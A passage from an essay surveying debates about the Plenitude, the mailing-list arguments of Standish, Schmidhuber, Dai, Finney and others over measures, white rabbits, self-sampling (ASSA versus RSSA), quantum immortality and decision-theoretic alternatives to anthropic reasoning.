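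Standish's conclusion about any single hallucinated rabbit would hold even if his figure were 10²⁷ times too large. The hallucination would then add only a thousand bits to the description of a world, and the ordinary version would still outweigh that particular hallucination by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

The comparison assumes that the rabbit is an addition to a world like ours. Nevin Climenhaga, in a comment on Tegmark's hypothesis that Astral Codex Ten reprinted, objected that most observers would be Boltzmann brains, which form by a chance arrangement of matter and have false memories of a world that never existed. Specifying such a brain directly would take many bits, so a preference for simple descriptions counts against it. But a universe with simple laws might produce Boltzmann brains by itself if it lasted long enough. We could not then infer from the simplicity of its laws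 whether we were ordinary observers or Boltzmann brains.

### Choosing the measure

In a message that Hal Finney quoted on Dai's list in May 2005, Paddy Leahy agreed that some measures get rid of white rabbits, but objected that "we can get whatever answer we like" by picking the right one. Leahy suspected that people in an obviously complex universe would write papers defending "natural" measures that give more weight to complexity. Leahy also argued that if Tegmark's reasoning is sound, we ought to consider all possible measures, which would require a measure over the measures, and so on without end.

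Finney accepted that this was a potential problem, but he denied that people favour simplicity only because of the universe they live in. He argued that the universal prior and algorithmic complexity had begun decades earlier as pure mathematics. The history supports him less than he suggests, because Ray Solomonoff published an early version of the universal prior in 1964 as a theory of inductive inference. It was already about prediction, and people judge methods of prediction by how well they work in this universe.

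Finney also argued that a measure leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, yet the system can carry out any computation and might allow intelligence to evolve. Stephen Wolfram had studied many simple systems of this kind and estimated that between one in 100 and one in 100,000 supported stable structures with interesting behaviour. The laws of our universe look far more complicated than the rules of these systems. Finney concluded that if simple worlds have the most weight, then either our universe is much simpler than we think or these very simple worlds cannot produce stable living beings.

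Schmidhuber compared several measures and found that some favour simplicity more than others. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the 2000 paper he mentioned in his letter to Tegmark, he conceded that one of them only partly justifies Occam's razor. Under that measure, any particular complicated universe is very unlikely, but the total weight of all universes above a given level of complexity does not shrink to zero as that level rises. An observer would therefore always have some chance of living in a maximally complex universe, which is much what Malcolm had feared.

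Schmidhuber preferred a measure he called the speed prior, which favours universes that are quick to compute. He reasoned that if a Great Programmer has limited resources, universes that take a long time to compute should be unlikely. Under his rule, the combined probability of all outputs that take longer than time t to compute is at most inversely proportional to t.

Schmidhuber returned to the idea in *The New AI*, which gives a procedure for this that uses coin tosses. A computer runs a program under a time limit. Each time it reaches the limit, a coin is tossed, and heads doubles the limit while tails ends the run. Whenever the program needs a new bit, another toss supplies it and the limit is halved. This makes both long programs and slow programs unlikely.

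True randomness would take infinitely many bits to specify, so on this view it cannot exist. Schmidhuber predicted that a pseudorandom generator, a short and fast program whose output only looks random, determines when each neutron decays. People could fail to notice this, just as the binary digits of π look random although a short program computes them. He also predicted that large-scale quantum computers "will not work well", because they would require too much computation.

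In *Why do particles decay randomly?*, Standish took the conventional view that decay must be completely random unless hidden variables underlie quantum mechanics. He thought John Bell's theorem and Alain Aspect's experiments had basically ruled out hidden variables. But the usual conclusion is that this work excludes only local hidden variables, which involve no influence faster than light, and Schmidhuber explicitly allowed for nonlocal regularities.

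This disagreement partly answers Leahy, since two measures that both favour order lead to different predictions about neutron decay. Finding the generator would strongly support Schmidhuber, but he admitted that failing to find it within any fixed period would not refute him. A working large-scale quantum computer would be much clearer evidence against the speed prior.

### Dai's black box

A measure can also favour order so strongly that no evidence overcomes it. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagined aliens selling black boxes that solve the halting problem. Given any program, a box answers correctly whether the program will ever stop. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can and find no mistakes, but an artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids anyone to buy the boxes. Its designers gave it the universal prior, under which such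 boxes have a probability of zero, so it attributes every correct answer to luck.

Ben Goertzel passed on a repair suggested by a colleague, Moshe Looks, in which the machine gives some probability to a box that works only for programs up to a certain size S. Dai replied that this probability would be about 2⁻ˢ, since the information needed to answer all those questions cannot be compressed below about S bits. Even after the box had passed every test up to size S, the machine would give it only a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of working for programs 100 bits longer, whereas a person would become more confident with each success.

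A prior based on a more powerful computer has the same problem, because there is always a still more powerful computer to which it gives zero probability. Dai had therefore proposed a measure based on set theory. In a formal language with n symbols, a description l symbols long adds n⁻ˡ to the weight of whatever it describes. This measure gives the aliens' box a nonzero weight, but it gives zero weight to a device that decides the truth of every statement in set theory, because no finite description in that language picks out such a device. Dai considered such a device very unlikely but not impossible, and wondered whether the formalism or intuition was wrong.

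Finney was willing to blame intuition. He wrote that anyone who really believes in the universal prior should conclude that the aliens are cheating, and that evidence about the prior should come from mathematics and logic rather than from experience. His position is internally consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier reply to Leahy, which treated the measure as somewhat more credible because observation could refute its predictions. It is also awkward for anyone who defends the Plenitude because it leaves nothing out, since a possibility with zero weight may exist, but nobody who reasons with that measure could ever come to believe in it.

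### Lewis without a measure

Lewis's worlds raise the same problem. Bricker (2014), in *David Lewis*, explains that recombination also allows a thing to exist without whatever accompanies it in our world. A duplicate of our past can therefore be followed by almost any future, including one in which a rabbit appears at noon.

Lewis (1986) replied to this objection in "A Road to Scepticism?", section 2.5 of *On the Plurality of Worlds*. He argued that everyone already accepts that induction could fail in countless ways, and sensible people trust it anyway. Modal realism says these possibilities are concrete worlds, but it doesn't add any new ones, so he argued that it gives no new reason to distrust induction.

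If this works, Lewis does not need a measure, and Leahy's charge does not apply to him. But he also does not explain why the world is orderly. He assumes that expecting order is reasonable, while Standish tries to derive that expectation from the ensemble.

The philosopher Simon Friederich has argued that modal realism ought to imply that observers with reliable induction are typical across the possible worlds. In his argument, as presented in *Modal Realism and Anthropic Reasoning*, modal realism fails because it clearly implies the opposite. Calling these observers untypical in an infinite collection requires some way of comparing them with other observers, so Friederich's argument brings back the choice of measure that Lewis had avoided.

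The main question is whether it matters that the deceived observers are real. If you learned that a hundred people with exactly your memories exist, and that ninety-nine of them will see gravity stop tomorrow, you would seem to have a better reason for alarm than the mere possibility that gravity might stop, which anyone can consider at any time. Lewis has to deny that the existence of such people affects what you should expect. Standish accepts that it does when he adopts the self-sampling assumption, so he needs the orderly worlds to have more weight.

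## Anthropic reasoning inside the Plenitude

If everything possible exists, some observers will see gravity stop tomorrow and others will have an ordinary day. The theory implies both observations, so neither could refute it. We can derive predictions from it only if we add a rule about which of these observers we should expect to be.

In *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?*, a post to Dai's list, Nelson (2007) described three infinitely large groups of people. The first lives in a universe that follows known physics until 1 November 2007 and different laws after that. The second lives in a universe that follows known physics all year. The third lives in a universe of uniform gas, where a chance fluctuation temporarily looks like our world. In October 2007 all three groups had the same evidence. We are confident that our physics will continue to hold, but counting people can't justify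 this, since all three groups are infinite.

Nelson was answering Dai, who had written that he did not see exactly what the problem was. Dai argued that if everything exists, then people in lawful universes must exist, and they have no more to explain than a lottery winner does. He admitted that this did not satisfy him either. Nelson replied, in the same message that described the three groups, that someone who won the lottery every day would suspect something other than luck.

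### Self-sampling and the reference class

Under the usual rule, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the class of all observers. Bostrom introduced the term to the list. Applying the rule requires deciding who counts as an observer, which defines the reference class. If bacteria count, you should be astonished to be human, since they vastly outnumber people, but being human is no surprise if only beings who can wonder about this count. Marchal complained that every definition he had seen either made him likely to be a bacterium, left the measure ill-defined or presupposed a physical world.

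The doomsday argument applies self-sampling to birth order. If humanity went on to fill the galaxy, nearly everybody would be born long after us, so our early position is evidence that it won't. In the discussion that followed Dai's *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), Standish calculated that if the population kept growing exponentially, the argument would imply a crash within a century. He had found only one earlier period for which it predicted a decline, the golden age of ancient Greece. The population did fall around 200 BCE, but one match found in hindsight is weak support. Jesse Mazer, another subscriber, pointed out that the argument also depends on our knowing when we live. If a later civilisation runs many detailed simulations of its past, most people who seem to live early may actually live late.

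Bostrom also applied the rule to observer moments, the smallest units of conscious experience, instead of whole observers. This raised the new question of which moments the reference class should contain.

### ASSA and RSSA

Under the absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA), one reasons as if sampling from all observer moments, weighted by their measure. Under the relative version (RSSA), one samples only from the moments that could follow the present one.

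Suppose an observer's measure halves each year because she dies in half of the remaining branches. The years of her life then have weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which sum to 2. Under ASSA, the chance that she is in her first year is 1/2, and the chance that she is past her tenth is only 1/1,024. Under RSSA, someone in her tenth year considers only the living successors of her present moment. The eleventh year has a weight of 1/1,024, but it is the only year in the reference class, so its probability is that weight divided by itself, or 1. The same is true every year after that, so she always expects to live another year.

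The two calculations answer different questions, since ASSA estimates which year it is and RSSA predicts what comes next. Standish said much the same on Dai's list in July 2000, though he defined ASSA more narrowly, as covering only one individual's moments. He thought ASSA was the wrong rule for working out what age people should expect to find themselves, but suitable for some other questions.

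Mazer hoped to keep both. He compared observer moments to tanks of water that pump into one another. The level in a tank stands for a moment's absolute probability, and the share of its outflow that goes to another tank stands for the chance of experiencing that tank's moment next. Standish replied on Dai's list in June 2005 that a theory could contain both measures. But he considered the two principles incompatible, because they specify different measures for drawing one's own moment.

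Mazer also wanted each tank to take in as much water as it pumped out, so that the levels would stay constant. The observer whose measure halves doesn't fit this condition. If the tanks all pump out the same fraction of their contents, and everything from the first goes into the second, the second must be as full as the first. For the second to stay half as full, half the water from the first has to go into somebody else's experiences. Mazer was willing to accept something like this, which he called "immortality with amnesia". Near death, a stream of consciousness might shrink to very simple moments and then grow into a different person with no memory of the earlier life.

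### Quantum immortality

In the many-worlds interpretation, someone who plays Russian roulette with a quantum trigger survives in some branches. The physicist Euan Squires observed that such a player should always expect to survive, since the player experiences only the branches in which they survive. Quantum immortality extends this reasoning to every danger.

The list divided over quantum immortality, which the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA) supports and the absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA) does not. The physicist Jacques Mallah called the ASSA camp "correct" and the RSSA camp "idiotic". If people lived forever without losing measure, nearly all their moments would come at enormous ages, yet nobody on the list was that old. Defenders of RSSA could reply that it does not sample from a whole lifetime. But RSSA selects among the moments that follow the present one, so it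 assumes that there are some, and a person who fears death wants to know whether that assumption is justified.

O'Brien's preprint *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (28 September 2025) argues that supporters of many-worlds can reject quantum immortality, but only by accepting some drawbacks. The argument addresses those who, like the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosopher David Wallace, want to assume little beyond the quantum state itself. It covers only deaths that occur at the instant of branching, leaving the victim no time to wonder about the outcome.

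The philosopher David Papineau holds that surviving the roulette is no evidence for many worlds, because many-worlds guarantees that somebody survives, but not that it will be me. O'Brien compares this with Roger White's objection to explaining life-friendly physics by a multiverse, which is that many universes make it likely that some universe permits life, but not that this one does. If Papineau's argument works, White's seems to work too. That would be a problem for a believer in the Plenitude, because Tegmark's explanation of why we see three dimensions of space is of the kind White rejects.

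Papineau's argument also requires "me" to mean something more than a body and its memories. Otherwise "I am the survivor" is trivial, since nobody else is left after the experiment for "I" to refer to. Carroll explicitly rejects any such essence.

The dispute is harder to settle when the player looks ahead. She can ask what will happen, which includes the branches where she dies, or what her successors will experience, which excludes those branches. O'Brien finds no objective basis for deciding which question a rational person should care about when only her own experience is at stake, but prefers the second on intuitive grounds. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that we will live forever. Most deaths are also gradual, and even a guaranteed successor might not be healthy.

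### Why the observed world contains the observer

So far, everyone in these examples has lived in the world they observe. Standish's theory gives the simplest experiences the most weight, so it needs to explain why we see a world complicated enough to contain us. His formula weights an experience by the number of bits an observer reads, and the observer itself adds nothing to the total. An observer who found a meaning after reading one bit would have an experience with a weight of 1/2, but the world they observed would have no room for a brain.

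In *Why Occam's Razor*, Standish assumed the anthropic principle but conceded that it is "by no means a trivial assumption", because we might live in a virtual reality whose laws could not have produced us. He remarked that the principle had proved valid so far.

His answer to the puzzle is that consciousness requires self-awareness. The world an observer sees must therefore include the observer, which rules out worlds too simple to contain one.

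This puts something recognisable as "me" in the observed world, but the anthropic principle requires more. Someone playing a video game can identify with a figure on the screen although the game's physics has no cells or neurons. She is self-aware and sees a world containing a body she controls, but that world could not have produced her. Our relation to our world is much closer, since a blow to the head changes what we think. Standish could add that a detailed body takes many bits to specify directly and far fewer if simple laws produce it by evolution. But he would then have to explain why the body must be detailed, since a cartoon figure would be enough for self-awareness.

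The premise is also open to doubt. Infants, and adults absorbed in music, seem to have experiences with little awareness of self. If those experiences count as observer moments, simple worlds come back into the reference class.

### Quantum mechanics from two assumptions

Standish also tried to derive the mathematics of quantum theory from what observers must be like. He assumes that observers experience time, and that the simple description we inhabit describes a changing ensemble of possible experiences, with an observer for each. An observer can't tell which of these it will be, so its own experience seems random. He also takes the standard axioms of sets and probability for granted. The derivation then runs as follows:

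1. Let ψ be the ensemble of experiences possible at a given time. An observation divides it into parts ψₐ, one for each outcome a, with probabilities that add up to 1.
2. Probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other add. Standish assumes that they can also be added when outcomes overlap. The total may exceed 1, so the sum no longer describes a possible outcome. He interprets it as combining observers who choose different measurements, with coefficients that say how many choose each.
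3. These coefficients begin as whole numbers. Since "the most general measure distributions are complex", he allows them to be complex numbers, which have the form x + iy, where i² = −1.
4. He defines an inner product, a rule that assigns a number to any two states, and shows that the states form a Hilbert space, the setting of quantum theory. The probability of an outcome is the square of the size of an inner product, as in the Born rule, which physicists use to calculate the odds of measurement results.
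5. Probabilities must keep adding up to 1 as time passes. Together with linearity, this gives the states' law of change the same general form as the Schrödinger equation.

He does not derive the rule that represents position and momentum in the theory, so the result alone cannot give the energy levels of an atom.

The third step is the weakest. Complex measures are not the most general, because mathematicians also use measures whose values are vectors with any number of components. Physicists have studied versions of quantum theory based on quaternions, which combine four real numbers instead of two. Generality alone gives no reason to stop at complex numbers. Standish had also argued that we should expect the simplest world compatible with our existence, but here he expects the most general structure. He could say that generality is simple because it leaves out restrictions, but that argument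 would also favor measures more general than complex ones.

He uses an electron's spin to explain what a measure of −1 could mean. Two states that differ only by a minus sign give the same results when someone measures spin along one axis, and opposite results along another. This is correct, but it is a fact of quantum mechanics, which he is supposed to be deriving. The example also requires only negative numbers.

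In the fourth step, Standish puts the probabilities into his definition of the inner product, so the Born rule just returns them for the measurement he starts with. The rule is informative because the same inner product also gives the probabilities for other measurements, but he does not prove that it does. His derivation is better evidence that quantum theory is compatible with an ensemble of observers than that such an ensemble must produce it.

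### Dai's alternative

Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, suggested doing without a reference class. He imagined an oracle that answers questions to promote some goal, such as social welfare. The oracle is not conscious, so most proposed reference classes exclude it. It simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself that has significant measure and is about to answer the same question. For each possible answer, it estimates what would happen if all these instances gave it, then chooses the answer with the best outcome. It never needs to know which instance it is. Dai proposed that a person betting on a coin should reason the same way.

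Mallah objected that a gambler still needs to know whether seeing heads has more measure than seeing tails. He also thought that anthropic reasoning was for finding things out, while decision theory was for getting what one wants. Dai replied that anthropic reasoning could not exist without decision theory. He wrote that if a belief never affected your actions, you "might as well believe anything".

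The following year, Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, tried to show that self-sampling could give bad advice. Four copies of a person must guess the millionth binary digit of π, which none of them knows. The experimenter shows two copies the correct digit and the other two the wrong one, and all four use the same strategy. In one version they are playing for prizes that go to the original person:

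| Strategy | Who is right | What the original receives |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the digit shown | The two who saw the correct digit | A television and a stereo |
| Guess the other digit | The two who saw the wrong digit | Two televisions |

The original prefers a television to a stereo, but would rather have one of each than two televisions. A copy who reasons by self-sampling assigns a 1/4 chance to being each of the four copies. Guessing the digit shown then gives a 1/4 chance of winning a television and a 1/4 chance of winning a stereo, while guessing the other digit gives a 1/2 chance of winning a television. The second guess looks better to the copy, although it leads to two televisions, which the original likes less than one of each.

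Dai had first described the rewards as pleasant experiences for the copies themselves, and Finney thought that these should just add up. A twentieth apple is worth less than the first because you are sick of apples by then, but in twenty separate universes you do best to eat your favourite fruit in every one. On 27 June, less than two weeks after his first message, Dai withdrew his claim and said he had probably been using the assumption incorrectly. He was right to withdraw it, because it is an error to value each prize separately when the strategy determines the whole set, though the probabilities of 1/4 cause no trouble by themselves.

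Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, described a more general procedure. A decision-maker identifies the mathematical structures that contain it, decides which of them it cares about, and chooses the option whose consequences across those structures it likes best. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai later called this message "a 2006 proto-UDT", an early form of the updateless decision theory he published in 2009.

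Dai also turned against a theory of his own. In 1999 he had combined the universal prior with ASSA, so that an observer moment has more weight if a shorter program can pick it out. List members called the combination UD+ASSA. It favours lawful worlds, and Nelson considered it the best solution he had seen. One of its strange implications is that you could increase your measure by building a unique arrow that points at yourself, because the arrow would make you easier to find. Nelson credited this example to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence.

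By September 2007 Dai had abandoned the theory, and he told the list why, starting with this case. A mad scientist has imprisoned you in a simulation and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. Every copy must then say whether the die landed on 0, and your family gets financial support if the answer is correct. Across the ten equally likely results, the correct answer is yes for 91 copies and no for nine, so ASSA gives a probability of 0.91 that the die landed on 0. But answering no gets your family the support in nine of the ten results. Dai would answer no, and he concluded that he could ignore the 0.91 probability.

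Stathis Papaioannou pointed out that the scientist copies you but not your family. If each correct copy received a reward, saying yes would pay 91 people and saying no would pay nine. A commenter on *udt2 and against ud assa*, where Dai later reposted the argument, defended the 0.91 similarly, noting that the family is paid once per universe rather than once per copy. If each of the 91 copies takes credit for 1/91 of the payment, saying yes is worth 0.91 × 1/91, or 0.01, and saying no is worth 0.09, which favors no by nine to one, as Dai wanted. Dai's example shows that one can decide without the ASSA probability, but it doesn't show that the probability is wrong.

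In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) argued that no computer is uniquely suited to define the universal prior. He added that without sampling, there is no need for an objective measure, and the weights can express how much a person cares about each outcome. In Nelson's thread, he applied this to the three groups. He considered himself to be living in all three universes but acted as if he lived only in the lawful one, because the others were too arbitrary for him to care much about.

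Nelson asked whether this was just probability under another name. Dai said that it almost was, but that caring allowed for preferences that probability could not represent. For example, someone might prefer eating an apple in one universe and an orange in the other, no matter which fruit is in which universe, to eating the same fruit in both. Standard decision theory excludes this preference because the better fruit in one universe would depend on what she eats in the other.

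Dai's approach avoids the reference class, but it doesn't give the prediction we wanted. Someone who cared mainly about universes where a rabbit appears at noon would bet that one would appear. When none did, she could say that she had also been living in a universe she cared less about, and Dai could not say she had misjudged the odds.

### Müller and the next experience

Müller's *Law without law* makes the same prediction without the sampling. He postulates that the chance of each possible next experience is its conditional algorithmic probability, given what the observer has experienced so far. This is roughly the universal prior restricted to outputs that begin with the observer's past. If the past is 010101... for a thousand bits, most of the weight belongs to short programs that continue the alternation, so the next bit will very probably fit the pattern. Under Standish's uniform measure,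 the chance of that was only one half.

Müller proves that an observer governed by these probabilities will, with high probability, eventually seem to live in an external world with simple probabilistic laws. He needs no reference class of people or bacteria, because he compares only continuations of one observer's experience. In this respect his postulate resembles the RSSA. It also has a similar difficulty with death, because it implies that there is always a next experience.

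The calculation does not require the ensemble to exist. It refers to all programs only in the way that the odds on a die refer to all six faces, without assuming that every face comes up somewhere. The observer should expect exactly the same things even if only one continuation occurs.

The Plenitude does not by itself explain why these probabilities hold, because the existence of every string does not determine how much weight each should have. Standish had to add a uniform measure and a rule about sampling, and Schmidhuber had to add a prior. Müller also has to assume his probabilities, which depend to some extent on the choice of universal computer, but he doesn't need to assume that the other continuations are real.
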